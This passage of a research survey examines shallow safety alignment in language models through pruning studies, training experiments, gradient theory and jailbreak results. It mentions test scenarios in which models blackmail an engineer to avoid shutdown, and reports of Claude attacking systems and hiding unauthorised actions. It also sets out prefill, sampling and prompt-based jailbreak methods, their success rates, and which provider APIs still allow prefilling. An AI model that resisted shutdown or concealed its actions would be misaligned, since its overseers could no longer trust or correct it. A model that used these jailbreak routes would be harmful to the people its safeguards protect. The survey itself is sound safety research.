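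| Model | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 93.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 37.1% | Not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
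| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Llama fits the prediction well. Orgad and colleagues also pruned Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Pruning made it refuse more, but once they removed refusal, pruning did little to stop harmful answers. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't seem to be enough to separate the weights behind harmful answers from the rest.

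The OLMo results suggest that the change happens in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse, and pruning can strengthen that refusal. Pruning also damages harmful answers that refusal can't block, but only after DPO. However, these are successive stages of one training run, so the cause could be DPO itself, the data used for it or more training. Orgad and colleagues say it would take a controlled experiment to tell these apart.

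Qwen complicates this view because its base model looks almost as separable as its chat model. Orgad and colleagues think its pretraining data included examples of refusal, and the base model refused or gave warnings in 48% of its answers before pruning and 79% afterwards. Refusals could therefore account for much of the base model's score. Repeating the test on the base model with refusal removed would help to settle whether they do.

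Model size also affects how easily harmful answers can be separated from other abilities. In the Qwen family, they were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with significant damage to those abilities at 7 billion, and easiest to separate at 14 and 32 billion. If this continues in larger models, researchers, most of whom study small models, may underestimate how far alignment reorganises the way models generate harmful text.

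### A narrow band for refusal, but not for harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues looked for the narrowest band of layers in which pruning had as much effect as pruning the whole network. A band counted as working if pruning it gave a StrongREJECT score within 0.05 of the score for pruning all layers. They tested each half of the network, divided any half that worked, and repeated this until neither part worked. They then trimmed the remaining band one layer at a time. If neither half of the network worked, they tried every run of consecutive layers half as long as the network, then runs a quarter as long inside the best one.

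| Model | Total layers | Band that removes refusal | Band that impairs harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 5 layers (11–15) | 16 layers (2–17) |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 6 layers (24–29) | None of 24 layers or fewer |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 7 layers (40–46) | None of 32 layers or fewer |

Orgad and colleagues found that pruning refusal weights only in layers 11–15 of Llama raised its harmfulness score to 0.72, compared with 0.69 when they pruned them in every layer. Pruning the weights for harmful answers in the most effective band of eight layers lowered the score only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.61. In Qwen-14B, pruning those weights in even the most effective band of 24 layers left the score at 0.36, compared with 0.13 for pruning them in the whole network.

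This is stronger evidence for a narrow band than the weight transplants, in which copying a few layers transferred only a small share of refusals. The two results are compatible. If refusal passes through several stages, breaking one stage can stop it, but copying one stage into another model won't recreate it. The search also stops once it finds a band that works, so it doesn't show that damage elsewhere would have left refusal intact.

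The contrast with harmful answers is less certain than it appears in the table, because the two searches removed very different numbers of weights. For refusal, Orgad and colleagues used the older method of Wei, Huang and colleagues, which prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own method, the one they used for harmful answers. If those weights were spread evenly, five of Llama's 32 layers would contain about 400 times as many pruned weights as the whole set for harmful answers. Refusal may therefore have broken within a few layers partly because so many more weights were removed there. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of weights in both searches.

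Orgad and colleagues say their results show that the selected weights are necessary for generating harmful text but not that they are sufficient, a limit that applies to any pruning experiment. A model with only those weights and zeros everywhere else would not work at all, so they are not a self-contained mechanism for harmful text. The weights are also necessary only in a limited sense, because 30 training examples were enough to restore most of the ability by another route.

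### Training that reaches beyond refusal

Whether a model behaves well when nobody has asked for anything obviously harmful seems to depend on other weights. Orgad and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Pruning the weights for harmful answers before the narrow training reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Pruning weights they had chosen using the bad advice reduced it in every case they tested, and often worked even when the later training used a different kind of bad advice.

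*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests put the model in fictional situations where it could act on its own and had a reason to do something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

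They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens, in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant made the same choice in both sets of examples, but in the new ones it was more likely to explain its values. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of these examples.

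Another dataset contained only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on the test-like examples had brought no improvement. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on test-like examples. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

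The advice format alone can't explain this result. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The quality of the reasons in the answers seems to have mattered more than the kind of situation.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In a smaller model, the advantage from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different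 descriptions of how they should behave.

These results are encouraging, but Anthropic's view in December 2026 was much less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey also describes Claude and other AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up unauthorised actions.

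The two documents don't completely contradict each other, since Kutasov and colleagues found both good and bad generalisation depending on the data. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement in a note about research priorities, not an experimental result. But Kutasov and colleagues tested only three kinds of misbehaviour and ran one broader audit, and they acknowledge that their tests could miss other situations in which Claude would act harmfully. They also found that Claude's answers about its own beliefs differed from its answers about what "Claude" believes, and this difference remained in Opus 4.5. It's reasonable to conclude that training can generalise well beyond its examples, but that developers can't yet rely on this.

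### Whether this contradicts the shallow view

The pruning results are compatible with the claim that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of unpruned models, while Orgad and colleagues compared the effects of pruning. Two models could predict nearly the same words throughout a harmful answer but depend on different weights to do so. The pruning results do count against the stronger claim that safety training changes nothing beyond the refusal.

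The undamaged Llama model fits the shallow view fairly well. On AdvBench requests with a harmful opening supplied, the chat model's harmfulness score was 0.58, not far below the base model's 0.66. Removing refusal as well raised the chat model's score to 0.79, so it was at least as capable of writing harmful answers as the base model. Qwen-14B fits less well. With an opening supplied, its base model scored 0.59 but its chat model only 0.17, and 87% of the chat model's answers contained a refusal or warning. Removing refusal raised the chat model's score to 0.64, but the low score before that shows that its safety training affects more than the words the opening replaced.

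The Anthropic experiments are about how many situations training affects, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure where in the text the trained models began to differ from the originals. In their sample answers, the advice-trained model lists its options and weighs each one before it acts. Training might have worked mainly by making the model start that way, with the better decision following from the text already written. A change that carries over to many situations could therefore still mainly affect the start of an answer. And a model that reliably stops partway through one kind of harmful answer might not do so for any other kind.

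Measuring KL divergence from the base model on the OLMo checkpoints would test whether the reorganisation of weights comes with changed predictions late in harmful answers. Harmful answers were much easier to separate after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. If the divergence late in those answers also rose between the two stages, the same training probably produced both changes. If it stayed low, training can rearrange the weights behind harmful text while leaving the text almost unchanged.

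## Whether standard training must concentrate on the start of the answer

Qi and colleagues explained shallow alignment only informally, saying that ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Three papers from 2026 try to derive the pattern from the mathematics of training. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) argues that the training signal disappears once the text so far settles whether the answer is harmful. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Lyu and colleagues argue that a model learns little from the later words of a refusal, because the base model can already finish a refusal that has begun. Bach and colleagues argue that gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, get weaker further into the answer.

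The explanations lead to different advice. If a shallow model is the best one under the usual objective, more training of the same kind won't deepen it, so developers have to change the objective. If training stops too early, more of it might be enough.

### Expected harm as an answer unfolds

Young starts from the usual reward objective, with harm in place of reward:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}\big)$$

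$\text{Harm}(y)$ rates the whole answer $y$ from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much reducing harm matters compared with staying close to the base model. Now suppose the model has written the first $t$ tokens. The expected harm of the finished answer, averaged over all the ways the model might continue, is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big]$$

This number is low after "I cannot" and high after "Sure, here is". Each new token can raise or lower it, but the average of its possible next values equals its current value, because the current value already averages over the possible next tokens. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

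The change $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ is how much one token alters the expected harm. Adding up all the changes gives the final harm:

$$\text{Harm}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] + \sum_t \Delta_t$$

Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\text{Harm}) = \sum_t I_t, \qquad I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t^2\big]$$

Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at position $t$. It is the part of the uncertainty about harm that this token resolves, on average.

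To find the training signal at each position, we can expand the gradient of expected harm. By a standard identity, this gradient equals the average of $\text{Harm}(y)$ times the gradient of $\log P_\theta(y)$. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and harm is a constant plus a sum of changes, one per position. Multiplying these out gives terms that pair the change at position $s$ with the log-probability gradient at position $t$.

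Most of these terms average to zero. If $s$ comes before $t$, the change has already happened when the model picks token $t$, and the log-probability gradient at $t$ averages zero. If $s$ comes after $t$, the change at $s$ averages zero whichever token the model picked at $t$. Only the terms with $s = t$ remain:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

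The training signal at a position is the covariance between expected harm and the token's score, which is the gradient of its log-probability. If every token the model could pick leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, and training does not favour one token over another.

### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9. Otherwise it starts to comply, and then it ends harmfully with probability 0.8 and turns back with probability 0.2. Expected harm is 0.08 before the model writes anything, 0 after a refusal and 0.8 after it starts to comply. If harm is either 0 or 1, its variance is $0.08 \times 0.92 = 0.0736$, which splits into two parts:

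$$\text{first choice:} \quad 0.9\,(0 - 0.08)^2 + 0.1\,(0.8 - 0.08)^2 = 0.0576$$

$$\text{later choice:} \quad 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.016$$

The first choice accounts for 78% of the variance. If the model could not turn back after starting to comply, every answer that started that way would end harmfully. The variance would then be 0.09, and the first choice would account for all of it.

The gradients differ even more. If a single logit (the number the model converts into a probability) controls each choice, the derivative of expected harm with respect to that logit is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.072$ for the first choice and $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.016$ for the later one, so the training gradient is 4.5 times as large for the first choice.

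The factor of 0.1 in the later derivative is the probability that the model reaches the later choice by itself. Someone who supplies the opening skips the first choice, so whether they get a harmful answer depends only on the later one. Training gives that choice little weight because it averages over the model's own answers. If the refusal rate rises to 99%, the later derivative falls to 0.0016, although the model is just as likely as before to finish a harmful answer that someone else has started. This makes Qi and colleagues' informal argument more exact.

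### The harm horizon

Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of tokens that completely determines whether the answer is harmful. Beyond that horizon, both the harm information and the gradient are zero. For example, if harm depended only on whether the first five tokens formed a refusal, the harm term would give no signal from the sixth token onwards.

For positions where harm is not completely settled, Young proves a limit on the size of the gradient $G_t$:

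$$\|G_t\|^2 \le \bar{F}\, I_t$$

Here $\bar{F}$ caps how sensitive the token probabilities are to the weights. A position with very little harm information must have a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small where there is a lot of harm information. Young also shows that when $\lambda$ is small, the KL divergence from the base model at position $t$ after training is at most roughly proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. This would account for the spike that Qi and colleagues measured over the first few tokens.

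The exact horizon is fragile because one number of tokens has to work for every answer. If even a rare answer reverses at token 400, the horizon is at least 400. Young notes elsewhere in the paper that language models give every token some probability, however small, so almost any harmful opening could still lead to a reversal. The zero-gradient result may therefore cover few positions in a real model, if any, and the argument would then depend mostly on the limit based on harm information. Young also acknowledges that harm depends on meaning rather than tokens, so a model might commit to harmful content early while its exact words are still undecided.

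*Shallow Preference Signals* gives some evidence of how early in an answer people's preferences become predictable. It trained reward models on shortened answers. With one dataset, accuracy on a standard test was 75.9% after training on full answers, 76.4% after training on the first 40% of each answer, and 69.9% after training on the first quarter. On the test's safety questions, training on the first quarter was nearly as accurate as training on full answers (80.3% against 82.2%). The pattern also held for answers written by people, so it isn't limited to text from language models.

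With another dataset, though, average accuracy fell from 88% with full answers to 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. Guessing would score 50%, so the first tenth gave slightly more than half of the improvement over guessing that full answers gave. Even a tenth of a long answer is usually more than a few tokens. These results support a signal that is stronger early in the answer, but they don't show that it ends after five words. They concern general quality as well as harm, and a reward model can miss late harm that a careful person would notice. Young's theory describes training towards whatever the reward model measures, including its mistakes.

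### What the best possible model would do

The result about KL divergence holds only for small $\lambda$, when training barely changes the model. Real safety training changes the opening of the answer a lot. Raising the probability of a refusal opening from 5% to 95%, as in the earlier example, takes a KL divergence of 2.65 nats.

The objective also has an exact solution for any $\lambda$, if the model is free to take any probabilities at all:

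$$P^*(y) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{-\lambda\, \text{Harm}(y)}$$

If the opening determines how harmful the answer is, the factor $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$ is the same for every continuation and cancels. The best model then continues exactly as the base model would, so Young's conclusion about this case holds even if the penalty is not small.

The solution is very different when the model can still turn back. Take the model in the worked example as the base model and set $\lambda = 5$:

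| Event | Base model | Best model under the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to comply | 10% | 2.2% |
| Ends harmfully after starting to comply | 80% | 2.6% |

The best model turns back from a harmful answer 97% of the time, even when someone else supplies the opening. It differs from the base model much more at the later choice than at the first, so it isn't shallow. The standard objective therefore favours a shallow model only if the opening determines whether the answer is harmful.

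The theory and the measurements also compute divergence over different answers. Young's KL divergence averages over answers that the model writes itself, in which the later choice seldom comes up. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers that the aligned model would almost never write. If someone applied their method to the worked example, the best model would diverge from its base model far more at the later choice than at the opening, the reverse of what they found.

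### Refusals that the base model can already finish

Lyu and colleagues study imitation and DPO rather than reward training on the model's own answers. Their argument depends on a property they call autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of answers if, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which it always gives the answer's next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. They assume base models have it on both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety-training data.

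In imitation training, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The derivative is 0.95 for a token at 5% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. If the base model already gives each remaining token of a refusal a probability near 1 after "I cannot", those tokens provide almost no training signal.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a limit on the gradient from each late token:

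$$\big\| \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{:t}) \big\| < \frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a cap on how sensitive the logits are to the weights. The DPO gradient contains the same kind of term for the refusal and for the harmful answer that training teaches the model to avoid, so the limit applies there too. They then extend the result over many training steps. A small update leaves the late tokens nearly as predictable as before, which keeps the next update small as well.

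The proof needs the model to be nearly certain of the next token, but in the base models Lyu and colleagues measured, the next token's probability levelled off at only about 0.5 on average. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption and reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is $0.14C$, but with $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is $2C$, which is too loose to show that late gradients are small.

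By the simpler formula, a token at 50% probability still gets a signal of 0.5, about half that of a token at 5%. A typical refusal has many more late tokens than early ones, so the late tokens' combined signal could easily be larger than the opening's. Once training has raised the opening tokens to 95%, the signal for each drops to 0.05, well below that of a later token at 50%. Partial saturation can therefore explain why the opening changes first, but not why training would stop there.

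The result for many steps also requires the maximum step size to be inversely proportional to the number of steps, so the total distance the weights can move stays below a fixed limit. The theorem therefore shows that a limited amount of training stays shallow, but not that training stays shallow however long it continues. It also assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens.

Saturation may not be needed to explain why imitation training concentrates on the start of the answer. If every example answer is a refusal from its first word, its late tokens come after a refusal, and learning them better wouldn't teach the model to stop in the middle of a harmful answer. DPO is a better test of saturation because its data include harmful answers. If the late tokens of those answers have probabilities near 0.5, DPO should have a real effect on them. This fits loosely with Orgad and colleagues'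 finding that OLMo's ability to give harmful answers became easier to separate from its other abilities after DPO, although they didn't measure the model's predictions late in the answer.

Independent measurements support a weaker version of the saturation argument. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model is choosing between, for base and aligned Llama models on tasks such as answering exam questions and writing news or stories. The branching factor usually fell as the text got longer in both kinds of model. When they substituted different openings, they found that the fall comes largely from the model conditioning on its own earlier words, not from alignment. A short opening in the style of an aligned model also made a base model's branching factor drop quickly.

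Alignment reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, with the largest drop at the start, from as high as 12 to about 1.2. But Yang and colleagues could raise it again by inserting unexpected text. So a model's options tend to narrow as it writes, but not permanently. The experiment used ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how many options remain in the middle of a harmful answer.

### Whether gradients fade along the answer

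Bach and colleagues give two reasons why later tokens should get a weaker training signal. They say that later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the gradient. They also say that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parts of the model that handle them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

The dilution argument fits older recurrent networks better than current language models. A recurrent network passes information along one token at a time, so a gradient must travel back through every step. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chat models, the gradient from token 200 passes back through the same number of layers as the gradient from token 1, and attention can connect distant tokens within a single layer. The argument also isn't specific to harm, so it would apply to pretraining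 too. If late gradients were generally too weak to learn from, models would have trouble learning anything about the later parts of long documents during pretraining.

The point about influence is sounder, because an early position receives gradients from later predictions through attention. But the same weights process every position, so those gradients don't update a separate set of weights for early positions. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position that could test their claim, but they report no values for it.

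They do offer base-favoured tokens as a sign of incomplete learning. But these are the tokens to which the aligned model gives a lower probability than the base model does, so an exact copy of the base model would have none, despite having had no safety training. The count shows where training has lowered probabilities, so a high count can't show that training had no effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, reports that base-favoured tokens became more frequent after extra training meant to complete the alignment, which makes sense if the count measures change but not if it measures incomplete learning.

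### Weights that every position shares

Training can't adjust only the opening, because the same weights produce the whole answer. Young's main result about KL divergence treats each position as if it had its own parameters, but an appendix drops this assumption. The weight update then depends on the sum of the gradients from all positions, and it can change the model's predictions even at a position where its own gradient is zero.

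Young calls these late changes incidental and predicts that they won't help with safety, so an aligned model should differ from its base model late in a harmful answer but be no more likely to return to a refusal. This could explain the divergence that Bach and colleagues still found after the first 20 or so tokens. If so, late divergence isn't proof of deep alignment.

The proof behind the prediction doesn't rule out a rise in the probability of "Sorry" halfway through an answer. It shows that changes beyond the harm horizon are uncorrelated with expected harm, but expected harm is constant there by definition, so any change would be uncorrelated with it. If training adjusts the weights shared across positions so that the model apologizes in response to harmful content, some of that effect could easily carry over to later positions.

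Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models that Orgad and colleagues tested, seems to contradict the prediction, because it was much less harmful than its base model even after a harmful opening. Young could reply that the opening was too short to determine whether the answer would be harmful, or that the model's training data included examples of recovery. That might be right, but the prediction is hard to test unless someone measures the harm horizon separately. Orgad and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are closer to the prediction.

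### Optimal or unfinished

Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". Bach and colleagues describe shallow alignment as incomplete learning that further training can finish. The disagreement is partly about wording, because both expect ordinary training to produce shallow alignment. The longer version of Bach and colleagues' paper also says that the pattern "emerges inevitably from autoregressive training dynamics".

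They differ on whether a shallow model is optimal under the training objective. That depends on whether the first few tokens settle how harmful the answer will be, and often they seem not to. Aligned models sometimes turn back after a harmful opening, and an answer that starts "Sure, here is" may contain nothing useful to a criminal. If the harm rating takes this into account, the exact solution favours a model that recovers, and a shallow model falls short of it. If the rating counts any answer that starts by complying as equally harmful, recovering does not improve the rating, and Young is right.

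More training may not easily finish the learning, because the training signal at the later choice shrinks as the model learns to refuse. A developer could run ordinary training for much longer and see little change, even though a model that also refused at the later choice would score better on the objective.

Bach and colleagues made their models more resistant to harmful openings through extra training. This training penalised the tokens in harmful answers that the base model favours, and taught the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the difference between the aligned and base models. The result doesn't settle whether standard training must concentrate on the start of the answer, because Young would also expect a new objective to help.

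A better experiment would keep the harm rating and the KL penalty the same but begin some training answers with harmful openings. If the model learned to recover, the rest of the answer must still have been able to change the harm rating, and alignment would probably be shallow because standard training has too few such openings. Researchers could also estimate harm information directly by cutting harmful answers off at different points, sampling many continuations from each point and rating the results. None of the three papers reports either test.

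### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's own solution is to change the objective. It adds a penalty whenever the model, partway through a harmful answer, gives too little probability to a set $R$ of recovery tokens such as "Sorry":

$$\mu \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \big(1 - P_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

The partial answers come from a separate collection of harmful openings, so training no longer depends on the model producing them. The number $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can weaken the penalty at later positions. Young offers this as a theoretical basis for recovery training, in which developers train models on examples that begin harmfully and return to a refusal.

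Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to the penalty has a simple form. If the base model would pick a recovery token with probability $p_0$, the new probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1 - p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0} + \beta, \qquad \beta = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$$

The penalty adds a constant $\beta$ to the log-odds of returning to refusal, which multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$. If the base chance is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, and $\beta = 5$ multiplies them by about 148, to about 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. This change adds about 2.1 nats of KL divergence at that position, nearly as much as the change at the opening in the earlier example.

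A base chance of 1% per token is probably too high, since it would produce a refusal in most long answers. Suppose the chance is 0.01%. A shift of 5 then raises it to about 1.5% per token. Over 200 tokens, this raises the chance of at least one recovery token from 2% to 95%, with a KL divergence of about 0.06 nats per token.

The effect can fade quickly when $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shift at token 100 is only about 1.85, which raises a 1% base chance to 6%. Keeping $\gamma$ at 1 avoids this, but the model then has to depart from its base model at every position, and Young warns that it may lose some fluency or knowledge as a result.

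The formula assumes that harmful openings are as common in the model's own answers as in the separate collection. An aligned model hardly ever writes such openings, so the effective shift could be much larger. This change would barely affect the KL penalty, which is averaged over the model's own answers.

The penalty also rewards recovery tokens rather than refusals. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which can appear in a harmful answer without the model starting to refuse. And the penalty can only amplify a tendency that the base model already has, much as Shida and colleagues argue that safety training makes existing refusal behaviour more likely. If the base chance is one in a million, reaching even 50% takes a shift of 13.8 in log-odds. Young adds that a real transformer may be unable to learn the ideal response to every harmful opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* found a readable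 harm signal deep into answers, so getting the model to act on that signal mid-sentence may be harder than getting it to recognise harm.

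## How far shallow training explains jailbreaks and fine-tuning failures

If safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, anyone who gets a model past those words should usually get the rest, whether they write the words themselves, find a prompt that makes the model write them, or retrain the model until it does. Qi and colleagues proposed shallow alignment as a shared cause of these failures. Later evidence mostly supports this explanation for why a harmful answer continues once it has begun. It is much less clear that shallow alignment explains why the answer begins, which often depends on how the model interprets the request.

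### Supplying the opening

Qi and colleagues tested the idea directly by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of each harmful answer from their divergence measurements and having it write the rest.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The rate was close to zero when no tokens were supplied. Supplying the first five tokens produced about three-quarters of the total rise, and going from 20 tokens to 40 made almost no difference. This is what we'd expect if most of the protection lies in the opening tokens.

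The rate also levelled off well short of 100%. Strict scoring probably explains part of this, since even the base model reached only 68.6% on the same instructions. In some cases, the model may have gone back to refusing.

Models newer than Llama-2 have the same weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Their 179 harmful requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They used 23 types of opening, with five versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if two automated judges both rated the answer as substantial help. For most of the six large recent models they highlight, at least one opening worked on nearly every request. The most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still gave harmful help on 75% of requests.

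Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family, but the test couldn't reveal moderate differences. The attacker had 115 tries at each request, so the attack success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model.

Success varied widely with the type of opening. Openings that agreed to help in general terms succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over the six models. Openings that agreed and named the subject succeeded on 47.1%, and the most effective type on 73.7%. If safety depended only on whether the first few words were a refusal, a general agreement should have worked much better. These models can apparently still refuse after agreeing to help. The Llama-2 experiment doesn't show whether this ability is new, because its openings came from actual harmful answers and so were usually specific.

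Supplying an opening also doesn't always work as well as removing a model's refusals. In a preliminary comparison, Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge pairs of harmful answers, one from a model given an opening and one from an "uncensored" copy with weights edited to remove refusal. GPT-5.2 preferred the uncensored copy's answer in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct, but in only about 13% for gpt-oss-120b. Safety training may therefore still limit the Qwen model's answer after the opening, although an awkward opening could also have made the rest of the answer worse.

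*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports an even starker result. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers started its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. This is close to the extreme case that Qi and colleagues described. But a few lines of text is longer than a few tokens, and it could change how the model interprets the request as well as getting it past a refusal. The result therefore shows that the refusals are fragile, but it doesn't establish exactly how many tokens deep they go.

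### Who can still write the opening

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can write the opening of its response. For models that run on a company's servers, the company decides whether to allow this. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended the technique for ordinary purposes such as getting an answer in a fixed format. Anthropic removed the option as of Claude 4.6, according to Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a request with an opening now returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Do said the company had no plans to allow prefilled openings.

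Several other providers let users write the start of the model's answer. Moonshot AI offers this for Kimi K3 and suggests using it to finish answers that were cut off or to keep a character consistent in role play. Alibaba Cloud has a similar option for Qwen models, as does Huawei Cloud for models it hosts. A test feature in DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lets users supply the model's reasoning as well as the start of its answer. LiteLLM, software that connects to many providers, also lists Mistral in its guide *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*.

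Removing the prefilling option protects a company's own service but doesn't make the model's training any deeper. It also makes the weakness harder for outsiders to measure, so most published prefilling results come from open-weight models.

### Getting the model to write the opening itself

An attacker who can't supply the opening of a harmful answer may still be able to make the model write that opening. If alignment training is shallow, the harmful answer is unlikely only because its opening is unlikely, so the attacker only needs to make the opening more likely.

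Some attacks use an automated search for text that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. The search usually targets only the opening of the answer. Qi and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if the opening largely determines what follows. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one such attack succeeded on 36.5% of the HEx-PHI instructions and 65.6% of those in AdvBench.

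These attacks may work by changing more than the opening of the response. The text they add stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it can affect every later token too. Prefilling is a cleaner test of token depth because it leaves the request unchanged.

Repeated sampling doesn't need to make the opening more likely, because it gives the opening more chances to appear. Suppose a model fails to open with a refusal 2% of the time and always finishes the harmful answer when that happens. In 50 tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

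$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

If the model failed just as often but then went back to refusing 95% of the time, the chance would fall to 0.1% per try and about 5% over 50 tries. An ordinary test with one try per request would barely distinguish the two models.

Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54.9% of HEx-PHI prompts by trying different sampling settings. Some newer models give harmful answers even at their default settings. Struppek and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 each harmful question 115 times without supplying the start of its response, and it gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the questions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next did so for far fewer questions in the same test, but they still gave harmful responses when the start was supplied. Token depth explains why a single harmful opening can lead to a full harmful answer, but it doesn't explain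 why some models produce such openings more often than others.

### Jailbreaks that act before the first word

Other jailbreaks use only the prompt and can be just as successful as prefilling. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request they tried. Prefilling succeeded 99.6% of the time, and an attack that changed only the user's prompt succeeded 100% of the time without any control over the opening of the response.

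This doesn't refute the shallow view, since the prompt could have worked by changing the opening of the response. But we would then also need to know why the model started to comply. *HARC* looks for the answer in the harmfulness and refusal directions. For three types of successful jailbreak, it measured the signal along each direction before Llama-3.1-8B had written anything, and the corresponding signals while the model wrote the harmful answer.

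| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | High | Low | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Low | High | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

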